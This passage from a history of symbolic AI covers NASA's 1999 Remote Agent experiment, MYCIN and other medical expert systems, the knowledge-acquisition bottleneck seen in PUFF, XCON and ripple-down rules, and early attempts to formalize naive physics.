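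The planner's model represented time, which STRIPS did not. Under its rules, for example, the ion engine had to be in standby immediately before and after thrusting, the craft had to hold a constant direction while thrusting, and thrusting took 2,416 watts. A plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute on board.

Livingstone's model listed 57 components and the modes each could be in. The components included twelve switches, twelve switch sensors and eight thruster valves. A switch could be on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off or "unknown". If the executive turns a switch off but the current sensor still reads 0.3 amps, the reading rules out the combination "switch off, sensor working". The remaining possibilities include "switch still on" and "sensor broken", and Livingstone searches for the likeliest combination that agrees with all its readings. It then uses the same model to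 find the least demanding repair, such as sending the command again. Unlike Shakey's monitor, it could diagnose a faulty sensor.

This is the kind of model the assumption is about, and Bernard and colleagues contrast it with the rules of expert systems. Livingstone's model was causal but coarse, which made it quick to write and use. For example, a switch can stick because its driver has failed or because too much current has welded it shut. If both faults had the same symptoms and repair, the builders needed only one entry, "stuck".

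That partly solves the qualification problem. A switch can fail for endless reasons, but it can affect the rest of the craft in only a few ways. The "unknown" mode covered whatever the builders left out, so Livingstone could detect that a part had failed in a way nobody had foreseen, though the mode didn't specify what the part would do next. The builders also left out some faults deliberately. They gave the power buses no failure mode because they thought such a failure too unlikely, and too serious, to be worth diagnosing. They did model some equipment outside the experiment so that, unlike most expert systems, Livingstone could request that the experiment be aborted if that equipment was in a state the program was not meant to handle.

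### Five days in May

When the flight test began on 17 May 1999, the planner unexpectedly abandoned far more partial plans than it had in a rehearsal the day before. The team later found that the file of target asteroids on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had solved a problem that nobody had rehearsed, though it was well within the planner's scope.

The team could not wait for equipment to break, so it fed the program false readings. In the first run, the readings made the camera's switch appear stuck on. The executive and Livingstone tried several times to turn the camera off and then stopped, and the planner produced a new plan that left it on.

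Early on Tuesday the Remote Agent failed to send the command for the ion engine to stop thrusting. Two threads of the executive, parts of the program that run side by side, were each waiting for a signal from the other. The programmers had left out a critical section, which prevents one thread from interfering while another is partway through an operation. Without it, the result depended on which thread acted first, and the order that left both waiting had never occurred in thousands of such races on the ground. The spacecraft was in no danger. The team sent commands to investigate and then stopped the experiment, with about 70 percent of its objectives met.

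The deadlock was caused by an error in the code around the world model. The model's statements about the engine and other equipment were all true, and the team's repair changed the code for carrying out plans. Correct models of objects, causes and time cannot prevent this kind of error. The deadlock is therefore evidence against the hope that good models are enough for dependable behaviour, though not against hand-specified models as such.

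The team designed and tested a six-hour scenario overnight and ran it on the Friday. They left out the repair because the mission's managers thought it had been tested too little to send to the spacecraft. This time there were three simulated faults. First, an electronics unit failed, and the Remote Agent fixed it by reactivating it, according to SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space*. Then a sensor failed. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a press release from JPL, which ran the mission, compares diagnosing this fault to telling a faulty engine from a faulty warning light. Finally, a thruster got stuck off, and the program switched to a different set of thrusters.

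A real fault also occurred when a message about the ion engine was lost on its way to the Remote Agent, leaving it with a wrong estimate of the engine's state. Bernard and colleagues write that repeating the readings at intervals would have prevented this, but that they had considered it beyond the scope of the experiment. Like a planner using the STRIPS rule, the Remote Agent treated the engine's state as unchanged because it had received no report of a change. The error was harmless, and the second run completed the remaining objectives.

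### Why the models held

"All objectives met" means the Remote Agent did each thing on a list at least once. It is not a success rate, and one of the two runs hung. The team had also chosen and rehearsed the simulated faults, so they were not a strict test of brittleness.

In two years the team filed 580 problem reports, 233 of them about the planner. About 45 percent of the planner reports concerned its model. Many new planning problems turned up in the last four months before the flight. In most of them the planner was working correctly but couldn't find a plan in time. Its testers had assumed that the craft needed at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. The team had also compressed a six-day scenario into two days, which removed the slack that had made planning easy. As the flight approached, a review board refused more and more corrections because each one would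 have needed thorough testing. The board often preferred to leave a known bug in the program and choose a scenario that avoided it.

Part of the systems' dependability therefore came from restricting the conditions they faced. SRI controlled the paint and lighting, and NASA chose the scenario. Spacecraft suit hand-built models unusually well because engineers design every part and nobody comes in and moves things. The builders could therefore complete a list of parts and faults, at a level of detail set by the available repairs. Sensors mattered just as much, since the models were useful only while the readings supplied the necessary facts. No one tested the effect of each condition by removing it separately, but the failures also suggest that these conditions mattered. Shakey's monitor had no defence against a wrong reading, and the Remote Agent reached a wrong conclusion about its engine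 when a single message went missing.

The ground team or the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection could shut down the Remote Agent with one command. When the Remote Agent hung, engineers on Earth noticed that the engine was still running, found the cause the same day and gave the program a new task it was unlikely to fail.

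## 1972 to 1994: medical expert systems and the edge of their scope

Doctors have no design that lists the parts of the human body, as engineers have for a spacecraft, and they often have to treat a patient before they know what is wrong. Even so, in 1972 a group at Stanford University began to write down rules for treating infections, and by 1979 their program, MYCIN, had done as well as specialists in a blinded test.

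### From general methods to specialist knowledge

STRIPS was a general planner that could work on any domain described to it. DENDRAL, another Stanford program, dating from the mid-1960s, worked only on chemistry. It inferred the structure of an unknown organic molecule from the fragments produced when a mass spectrometer bombarded a sample with electrons. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter from the MYCIN project, calls it the first AI program to emphasize specialized knowledge over general problem-solving methods. A chemist's rules about how molecules break up exclude many structures that a general search would have to consider. According to King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, builders learned from DENDRAL that intelligence depends on extensive, explicit knowledge of a field as well as on inference.

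MYCIN grew out of a plan for a program that would check doctors' prescriptions for antibiotics and warn of bad ones. The team realized that such a program would itself need expert knowledge of antibiotics, so they decided to build one that gave advice. They first considered storing medical facts in a network of linked concepts, as an existing program did to answer questions about South American geography, but they found infectious disease too untidy for this approach. The doctors on the team found IF-THEN rules easier to understand and criticize.

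### A rule and a consultation

MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, prints several, including Rule 37, slightly reworded here:

- IF the identity of the organism is not known with certainty, and it is gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it is aerobic,
- THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

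The gram stain is a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family that includes *E. coli*.

MYCIN mainly worked backwards from a goal, a method called backward chaining. To recommend a drug, it had to determine which organisms the drug needed to cover. To find an organism's family, it collected the rules that could establish one, including Rule 37, and checked their conditions in order. If a condition depended on a laboratory result, such as the gram stain, MYCIN asked the doctor. If other rules could establish the condition, it made the condition a new goal and repeated the process. If the organism was gram-positive, MYCIN dropped Rule 37 without checking the organism's shape.

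### Combining certainty factors

The 0.8 in Rule 37 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far the evidence supports a conclusion or counts against it. The doctor may be unsure of the evidence too. In Shortliffe's example, the organism is certainly gram-negative (1.0), probably a rod (0.8) and perhaps aerobic (0.6). MYCIN takes the lowest of these, 0.6, as its certainty that all the conditions hold, then multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

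0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Suppose another rule supports the same family with a factor of 0.5. MYCIN adds half of the remaining doubt:

0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74

More supporting rules bring the total closer to 1 but never past it. Any condition with a factor of 0.2 or less counts as not established.

Early versions of MYCIN had trouble with conflicting evidence. They totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter from the project, gives the example of eight or nine rules that together support a conclusion at 0.999. One contrary rule at 0.8 would cut this to 0.199, just below the threshold, so MYCIN would ignore the conclusion. From about 1977 the team divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals, which gives about 0.99 in this case.

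A certainty factor is a single number that stands in for all the exceptions nobody has listed, so it is little help with a particular exception. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) shows how this leads to errors. Suppose the radio, television and newspapers all report that thousands have died at Chernobyl, and each report has a factor of 0.6. Together they give 0.94. But if all three repeat a single telephone interview, they provide little more evidence than one report, and the model cannot represent this.

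In Heckerman's other example, Mr Holmes has a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. His rules are that a radio report of an earthquake implies an earthquake (0.9998), an earthquake implies the alarm (0.95), and the alarm implies a burglary (0.99). Multiplying these gives 0.94, which makes the radio report strong evidence of a burglary. But if Holmes already knows that his alarm is ringing, an earthquake should make a burglary less likely, because it explains the alarm. Adding a rule that an earthquake implies no burglary would not fix this, since the rule would also apply when the alarm was silent. Holmes needs a model of what causes what. Heckerman recommends belief networks, which represent the dependencies explicitly and follow the laws of probability.

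These flaws did little damage in MYCIN's own domain. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded the rules' certainty factors to coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. With a scale of 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1, the recommended treatment changed in one case. With a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three. MYCIN's chains of inference were short, and one drug often kills many kinds of bacteria, so it could recommend the right drug even when it misidentified the organism. Most of this tolerance came from the domain, and a program that had to name a single disease would not have had it.

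### The blinded test

The same ten cases came from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), the best evidence of MYCIN's competence, which first appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules on meningitis chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. The team ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases without changing the program.

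Five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries. They could use any reference books and had no time limit. The treatments the patients had received made a tenth set. Eight outside specialists, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions in random order and a standard format. They did not know that one set came from a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

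| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where a treatable organism was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
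| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, at 65 percent, while the faculty averaged 55.5 percent. Disagreement among the judges helps explain why the top score was not higher. In one case, four judges prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and rejected its advice. In all three cases where MYCIN's advice did not get majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone and the judges who objected preferred broader treatment. They disagreed about how cautious to be, and nobody reported an absurd prescription.

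The test suggests that MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's specialists at this task, which is impressive for a few hundred rules. It does not show that MYCIN was better, since MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on only ten patients. A statistical test did show that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but this is hardly surprising because the student scored 30 percent.

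The task was narrow, however. Every patient had infectious meningitis, so MYCIN could not make the mistake of treating a patient who had something else. A person had already read the notes and written the summary. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter on the project, reports that the developers never ran the tests they had intended to run on hospital wards, and that they stopped work on the program's medical knowledge base in 1978. It advises builders to use such programs on "closed world" problems, where a limited vocabulary can describe every case.

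### Two weeks of tetracycline

In a lecture published as *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), McCarthy gave an example of what lay outside that closed world. He imagined a doctor telling MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, McCarthy wrote, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. Cholera kills through fluid loss, so the patient needs fluids while the antibiotic works.

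This example comes from McCarthy's analysis of the program. He gave no record of a consultation, and no patient received the advice. He also expected any physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and to look elsewhere for how to treat it. But unlike the rusty car story, the example names the program and gives an explanation that readers can check against the rules.

MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. McCarthy argued that in a sense even patients were missing, because MYCIN collected facts about the current patient but had no way to refer to two patients and compare their infections.

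MYCIN also left out time. Its rules led from findings to a treatment, and McCarthy pointed out that they did not predict the treatment's effects. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered these effects, but the program contained only their conclusions. It could not work out when a patient would be ready to go home, or answer the question "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?" MYCIN barely had a world model, because it represented almost nothing about change.

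A builder could quickly fix the cholera case by adding a rule to give fluids, but that rule would not help with the next disease that kills faster than its drug works. To derive the advice itself, a program would need to represent that the drug takes days to work, that the patient is losing fluid meanwhile, and that people die if they lose too much. The situation calculus would not have been enough as it stood, because it describes each event by the situation that results, and here the drug acts while the patient is losing fluid. McCarthy called finding a convenient way to express common sense about simultaneous events "a major unsolved problem of AI".

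MYCIN did have a crude way to detect one limit of its knowledge. It replied "unrecognized response" when given the name of a bacterium that was not on its list, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, which scientists came to understand only after the program was finished. By McCarthy's account, it accepted cholera. It checked the words entered but not what a good answer would require, so it did not warn the doctor that antibiotics alone would not cure cholera in time.

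### Testing a whole field of medicine

INTERNIST-I, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, had a much wider scope than MYCIN, covering about 500 diseases across internal medicine. For each disease it listed findings, with numbers for how strongly each finding suggested the disease and how often the disease produced it. Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers published an evaluation in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1982, using 19 difficult cases that the journal had already printed as teaching exercises. The cases had 43 confirmed diagnoses in total, and INTERNIST-I found 25 of them. The patients' doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital had found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases at the hospital's invitation had found 35.

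INTERNIST-I did nearly as well as the hospital's doctors on problems hard enough for a journal to print, but its developers concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use. They noted, among other faults, that it could not reason about anatomy or time and that it sometimes attributed findings to the wrong causes. Doctors constantly use the order in which symptoms appeared and the positions of organs relative to one another. INTERNIST-I had far more medical knowledge than MYCIN, but it lacked much of what MYCIN had lacked.

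By the 1990s several diagnostic programs were on sale, including QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-I. In 1994 Eta Berner and colleagues published a comparison of QMR with three others, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel, in the same journal. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients. The testers entered each case using the program's own vocabulary, and each program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

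The correct diagnosis was on the list in 52 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the program. On average, the experts considered only 19 to 37 percent of the diagnoses on a list relevant, and every program left out more than half of the diagnoses the experts had thought reasonable. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and then accepted as relevant. A doctor who could pick these out might well find the list useful.

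Some of the correct diagnoses were missing from one or more of the programs' knowledge bases, and a program cannot name a disease it has no entry for. For the roughly 60 cases whose diagnosis was in all four knowledge bases, the success rate rose to between about 70 and 90 percent. Missing entries therefore seem to explain a good part of the failures, but not all of them. The diseases that all four teams included may also have been easier to recognize.

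These figures are much better evidence than a story about a car, because they include the successes. The programs did worse on hard cases and when their knowledge had gaps, as doctors also do, and nothing in the results is as absurd as diagnosing a car with measles. But every case in both studies was a real patient with a problem in internal medicine, so neither study tested the programs beyond their intended scope or measured brittleness directly. The studies found frequent error near the edge of what the programs covered, while the evidence of absurd answers beyond it still consists of anecdotes and analyses like McCarthy's.

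### Whether a specialist tool needs to know its limits

A defender of MYCIN can reply that it is unfair to judge a meningitis program on cholera. McCarthy accepted much of this. He wrote that MYCIN did reasonably well provided its user had common sense and understood its limitations. When a questioner at the lecture raised the point, McCarthy answered that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense. He thought it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any of its own.

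McCarthy had also asked specialists whether MYCIN was fit to sell to doctors for use on their own computers. Some said yes, if somebody kept it up to date with new drugs and diseases. Others said it was nowhere near usable, because it couldn't detect its own limitations. He suspected that the second group were underestimating doctors, since programmers tend to assume that their users are idiots.

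The defence works only if the user can tell when a case is outside the program's scope. A specialist in infectious diseases would dismiss the advice on cholera, but he has little need of MYCIN. Yu and colleagues thought it could be most valuable to practising physicians with limited experience of a particular infection, who are the least able to notice that its advice is incomplete. Cholera is an easy case for them because every doctor has heard of it. With a rarer disease, the doctor might have only MYCIN's advice to rely on, and the program would present it in the same way as its advice on meningitis.

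## 1977 to 1995: the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Stanford's researchers stopped adding medical knowledge to MYCIN in 1978, but by then they were already reusing its inference engine in PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests at a medical centre in San Francisco. To build PUFF, they copied MYCIN and deleted the rules about infections. Because the engine already existed, most of the work went into writing new rules. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) described PUFF and called the acquisition of knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building programs for practical use.

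The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck involves two tasks, getting knowledge out of experts and into a knowledge base, and then keeping it correct. Feigenbaum was mostly concerned with the first, though his group already had some experience with the second. Around 1967, DENDRAL was accumulating new chemistry so fast that the program was about to become too rigid to change, so the group moved its knowledge into separate rules.

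### Fifty-five rules about lungs

PUFF used measurements from an instrument the patient breathed into, along with facts such as age and smoking history, to print a diagnosis for the referring doctor. One of its rules concludes that there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) of emphysema if the patient's airways are obstructed, gas passes poorly from the lungs into the blood, and two measures of lung volume exceed set limits. PUFF's rules came from a single lung specialist, and Feigenbaum wrote that no current medical textbook recorded them.

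A knowledge engineer draws such rules out of an expert. Feigenbaum made the term by shortening Donald Michie's "epistemological engineering". For PUFF, the engineers and the specialist worked through 100 cases that covered the main lung diseases. As each piece of knowledge emerged, the engineers wrote it as a rule, added it to the program and ran more cases. Some of the diagnoses were wrong, although they followed logically from what the specialist had said. The gaps and inconsistencies sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated him. The engineers kept revising the rules with him and rerunning the program until they had 55 rules and most of the problems had gone.

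They tested the result on 150 cases not used to write the rules. PUFF's diagnoses matched an expert's in about 90 to 100 percent of them, depending on the disease and on whether the severity ratings had to be identical or could differ by one degree. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time, or under an hour per rule, and less than ten weeks of the engineers' time. PUFF had clearly captured the expert's judgement with little work, though the match doesn't show that the expert was right. The domain was small, and the input was mostly numbers from one instrument.

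Feigenbaum's group also built a tool, TEIRESIAS, to help with revision. When an expert disagreed with a diagnosis, TEIRESIAS led him back through the rules that had produced it until he found the faulty step. He could then change that rule or add another, and TEIRESIAS reran the case. This made faults much faster to find, but only after somebody had noticed a wrong answer.

### What experts leave unsaid

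Feigenbaum thought much of an expert's knowledge was private because the expert could not state it. "He knows more than he is aware of knowing", Feigenbaum wrote, suggesting that this was why doctors and scientists train as apprentices. But he was optimistic that someone patient could uncover this knowledge by taking the expert through many specific problems.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University had a similar experience with R1, the program that worked out which parts a computer order needed. Digital Equipment's experts could readily describe the main subtasks of configuring a machine. But according to KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history of the program, they often remembered an exception only when they saw a diagram that got it wrong. An impossible cabinet layout, for example, reminded them of a rule that had not come up in interviews. Wrong answers therefore help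 builders find missing rules, but only in the cases they happen to run.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe thought the difficulty began with how knowledge engineers understood knowledge. She spent several years from 1986 observing them in AI laboratories, and published her account in *Social Studies of Science* in 1993. The engineers talked of extracting knowledge, as if it were a substance in one expert's head. They relied on interviews and seldom watched experts at work, so they tended to treat an expert's description of his work as the work itself. Forsythe argued that this left out what experts do without being aware of it, and what they know through working with other people in a particular place. For example, a doctor may discount results from a laboratory she knows to be careless, or call a colleague when a case looks odd, but not mention either when asked for her rules of diagnosis.

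On this view, some brittleness comes from the way builders collect knowledge, and watching experts at work would reduce it. Forsythe based her account on observing the builders, and she didn't compare the failures of systems built from interviews with those of systems built by watching people work. Her account is therefore a plausible explanation of the gaps, but it doesn't measure how many came from relying on interviews. Better fieldwork might also have uncovered more knowledge than anyone could feasibly encode.

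*Learning Linear Causal Models*, a textbook chapter, includes the lack of human experts in some domains among the difficulties that make up the bottleneck. People want robots and computers to work in these domains, but there is no one to interview.

### XCON

Digital Equipment sold its VAX computers in many variations. A typical machine had about 90 components, including cabinets, cables, disk drives and their controllers, and by 1982 Digital supported about 420 components. A customer's order might leave out a cable or combine parts that did not fit together. According to Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, Digital had tried and failed to write a conventional program to check its orders. McDermott began work on R1, which Digital later called XCON, in December 1978.

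XCON worked forwards from the order. It kept a description of the partly configured machine in its working memory, looked for rules whose conditions matched that description, carried out one of them and looked again. If the order included a disk drive without a controller, for instance, one rule could add the controller and another could then find a place for it in a cabinet. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* that XCON finished by listing any changes the order needed and drawing diagrams of how the components fitted together.

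Before Digital relied on XCON, six experts checked its output for 50 orders in late 1979, spending one to two hours on each. After they found errors, the developers corrected the rules and reran the same orders. The rerun did not test XCON on unseen problems, because the developers had just corrected it for those orders. But from January 1980 the factory continually supplied new orders, and people who built computers from XCON's diagrams were likely to notice if a part was missing.

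KubeDojo takes most of the following rule counts from a retrospective that Judith Bachant and McDermott published in 1984:

| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 |
| End of 1980 | about 850 |
| 1982 | about 2,000 |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 |
| 1987 | about 6,200 |

By November 1983 XCON also had 5,500 component descriptions and could configure every system that Digital sold in quantity. According to a Middlesex University lecture page, which gives no source for its figures, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, was right 95 to 98 percent of the time and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. Other accounts put the saving as high as $40 million. These estimates depend on a guess about what the same orders would have cost without XCON. If the accuracy figure refers to whole orders, between 1,600 and 4,000 of the 80,000 were wrong. Digital could tolerate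 that because it had staff to catch and report the mistakes.

### Half the rules every year

Digital learned early that to take over the university's program, it needed people trained in knowledge acquisition to keep correcting and extending the rules. Wright (1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the program's product knowledge changed each year.

XCON gained about 2,900 rules between late 1983 and 1987, or roughly 800 a year. But the staff changed about 3,100 rules a year, half of XCON's 6,200, or about 60 a week. Most of these changes must therefore have been revisions or replacements of existing rules.

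Every change could also have side effects. When several rules matched the working memory at once, XCON's programming language, OPS5, chose among them partly by preferring those with more conditions, so adding a condition to one rule could change which rule ran first. XCON's developers had used this behaviour to control the order of work. Some of their knowledge about how to configure a computer was therefore implicit in the way the rules interacted, and a newcomer could miss it even after reading every rule.

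XCON still performed well in 1987, but it was becoming harder to change. Digital designed a new language, RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"), and began to rewrite the program in it. RIME required programmers to state which step of the task each rule served, such as proposing a part, ruling out alternatives or choosing among those that remained. Two rules could then interact only in ways that were visible in both. The new version was still unfinished, so Digital's staff could only estimate how much easier it would be to maintain. Digital's new products would still require just as many changes, though RIME could make each one safer.

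XCON is good evidence that people can specify a narrow industrial domain well enough to be useful, at a price a large company will pay. It is weaker evidence about unstated exceptions, because so many of its rules changed when the products changed. A rule for a cabinet that Digital no longer sold was out of date, but it may have been correct when somebody wrote it. A domain that changes more slowly is a better test of whether builders ever finish specifying one.

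### GARVAN-ES1 and ripple-down rules

GARVAN-ES1, a program at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, added comments to laboratory reports on thyroid hormones. The human thyroid gland changes much less from year to year than Digital's catalogue did. When the program went into routine use in 1984, experts accepted about 96 percent of its comments. After about four years of corrections, they accepted about 99.7 percent, but the knowledge base had roughly doubled in size.

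Some of those corrections reflected changes in the laboratory's tests, but many dealt with patients whom the original rules did not fit. The last few percent of cases thus needed about as many rules as all the rest. This looks like the qualification problem, in which builders can always find another exception, although the exceptions here also became rarer. Doubling the knowledge base cut the share of unacceptable comments from 4 percent to 0.3 percent, which is encouraging for a program that stays inside its scope.

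Paul Compton and Bob Jansen, who wrote about the program in the late 1980s, were troubled by how much labour it took to correct. Every correction meant editing a rule that other cases depended on, then checking that those cases still came out right. They concluded that experts justify their conclusions rather than report how they reached them, and that the justification depends on which other conclusions they are arguing against. A rule made from that justification is too general, because it leaves out whatever the expert and the engineer both took for granted at the time.

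Their remedy was to leave the old rule alone and attach an exception to it. Suppose a program has this rule:

- Rule: IF the pituitary's thyroid-stimulating hormone is high and thyroxine is low, THEN report an underactive thyroid.

A report comes in with those readings for a patient who is already taking thyroxine tablets. The expert rejects the comment, because the doctor already knows about the thyroid and needs to hear that the dose is too low. The program has kept the case for which somebody wrote the original rule, and it shows the expert how the two patients differ. She picks out the tablets, and the program adds:

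- Exception: IF the rule above applies and the patient takes thyroxine, THEN report that the dose is too low.

The program considers the exception only when the original rule has applied, so the exception cannot affect any case that reached its conclusion by another route. The stored case keeps its conclusion because that patient was not taking tablets. If the exception later fails, the expert attaches another exception to it. Compton and Jansen called these ripple-down rules. They are a simple form of nonmonotonic reasoning, since a further fact about the patient can change the conclusion. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, mentions a separate 1991 experiment in which rules with exceptions were the most natural way to encode an oil company's procedures manual.

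The method scaled well for this kind of work. PEIRS, a program at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, started with about 200 ripple-down rules in the early 1990s and grew to more than 2,000, covering many laboratory tests besides those for the thyroid. A pathologist added the rules without a knowledge engineer, usually in a few minutes each. An exception that applies in several places must be entered separately in each, but this repetition seems worthwhile because the pathologist can correct one comment without rechecking the whole program.

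Ripple-down rules made upkeep much easier, but they rely on a person who sees the program's answers and knows when one is wrong. A pathology laboratory has such a person, because a pathologist is responsible for the reports. A doctor who uses a program because she lacks the specialist's knowledge could not do this checking. The method also doesn't identify unforeseen cases in advance, since the expert adds each exception after the program has failed.

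### Learning the rules instead

A program might avoid the work of getting rules from people by finding the rules itself. Feigenbaum's group had tried this for chemistry with Meta-DENDRAL, which looked for rules about how molecules break up in a mass spectrometer. It first worked out which bonds in known molecules could have broken to produce the instrument's readings. It then started with a very general rule, roughly that any bond can break, and made it more specific step by step, dropping versions that the readings did not support. Finally, it merged overlapping rules and checked the remaining ones against contrary evidence.

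In some tests Meta-DENDRAL recreated rules the group had already got from its experts. It also found rules for a family of complex ringed molecules whose behaviour chemists had not fully worked out, and a major chemistry journal published the results. But it searched only among rules expressible in terms of atoms and bonds. Chemists had chosen those terms beforehand, so they still had to decide what the rules would be about, even though they no longer had to write them.

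John Holland of the University of Michigan proposed a more ambitious plan in his 1986 paper *Escaping Brittleness*. His programs, called classifier systems, described each situation as a string of ones and zeros. Suppose three digits record whether an object is moving, small and near. The rule "1##: flee" applies to anything that moves, because # matches either digit. The rule "111: approach" applies only to things that are moving, small and near. When both rules match, they compete, and the more specific one has an advantage. The general rule still provides an answer when no more specific rule matches. Holland hoped this would prevent the abrupt failures of expert systems.

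Each rule also has a strength, which changes with experience. A rule that wins a competition transfers part of its strength to the rules that gave it the chance to act, and a successful outcome adds strength to the rules active at the end. Over many attempts, credit passes back to the early steps that made success possible. A genetic algorithm then copies parts of strong rules into new ones, which replace weak rules.

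Credit passes back slowly through a chain of rules. In a chain of ten, the reward from a first success reaches only the last rule, and the first rule begins to benefit after about ten successes. When Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg reviewed the field in 1989, they found that long chains were hard to form and maintain. Trial and error is also unacceptable for learning about meningitis, unless the program can use old records or a simulation. Holland's programs still depended on people to decide what each digit in the string represented. If no digit represents whether the patient is alive, a skin-disease program cannot learn to rule out a car as a patient.

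### Why companies abandoned expert systems

In 1985, industry forecasters expected sales of expert systems to grow nearly elevenfold by 1990. Gaines later wrote that the forecasts for the AI industry did not seem to have come true. A list of tools for building expert systems had over 60 entries in 1997, but by 2000 most of the companies behind them no longer existed. This decline does not by itself show that the programs were too brittle for real work.

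Grandon Gill tested this kind of explanation in a survey published in *MIS Quarterly* in 1995. He telephoned companies to ask what had happened to expert systems built before 1988. About a third were still thriving, but most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned between 1987 and 1992. Systems fell out of use because their developers had left, because companies had trouble moving from development to maintenance or had changed their priorities, and in some cases because users had never accepted them. Poor technical performance and failure to save money did not explain most cases.

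These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that expert systems generally failed because they were brittle, though they don't rule it out in every case. Users may have rejected a program because it had given them one absurd answer, and a manager on the telephone might report only that they did not like it. A company could also have used a program only on problems too safe to expose its brittleness.

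Gill's findings weaken the case for brittleness more than the case for the bottleneck. The departure of a company's only knowledge engineer is an organizational problem, but it is fatal to a system mainly because the rules need constant attention and nobody else understands them. Digital avoided this by paying a whole group to maintain XCON. Feigenbaum had already listed a shortage of trained knowledge engineers among the field's difficulties in 1977.

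A count of the systems that companies still call expert systems also understates how much of the technique survived. Gaines describes how business software absorbed it, with managers writing company policy as rules on top of an ordinary database. Once people understood how such programs worked, they stopped calling them artificial intelligence.

Some systems of the old type also did well. At a fermentation plant of the drug company Eli Lilly, an expert system took over the routine data checks of an employee named Phil, saving him 40 hours a month. It paged him or an assistant whenever it detected a problem or its conclusion was uncertain, so a person handled the cases at the edge of its scope. Phil took early retirement in 1993, as did many of the plant's other experienced staff. Their departure made the stored rules more valuable but left fewer people who could tell when a rule was wrong.

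## 1979 to 2001: attempts to formalize everyday physics, time and change

Expert systems left out most of what people know about the physical world. XCON could find a place for a disk drive in a cabinet, but it had no rule about what happens to a dropped drive, and its users did not need one. In 1978 Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author on the situation calculus, began to circulate a proposal to write down everyday physical knowledge, which appeared in a book the next year as the *Naive Physics Manifesto*. Naive physics is what people know about physics without studying it, for example that spilt milk spreads, or that a rope can pull a cart but not push it.

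### Hayes's plan for a large theory

Hayes wanted researchers to formalize a large part of this knowledge in first-order logic before they wrote programs to use it. Drew McDermott (1987), in *A critique of pure reason*, recalled that the proposal was new and ambitious in scope and inspired a small community to take it up. (This McDermott later worked on PDDL and is not the one who wrote XCON.) Part of the proposal's appeal was that logic has an exact account of meaning. A model, in the logician's sense, is a possible world in which every axiom is true. Researchers can therefore criticize axioms without running a program, by looking for an absurd world that satisfies them all, such as the one where blocks turn green when a robot moves them.

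Toy domains do badly by this standard. A typical one has a table and a few blocks. At most one block can be on another, a block is clear if nothing is on it, and the robot can move a clear block onto another clear block. These axioms stay true if the blocks are people and "on" means "directly behind in a queue", because the last person in one queue can leave it and join the end of another. So the axioms don't capture what "on" means, which involves weight and support.

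Hayes thought researchers needed to formalize related concepts together, in clusters, rather than start small and add one axiom at a time. "On", for example, gets its meaning from its links to support, weight, shape and falling. He also thought that the shortcuts that make a toy domain easy get in the way later. Recording the one thing that each block is on is convenient, but it fails when a plank lies across two blocks.

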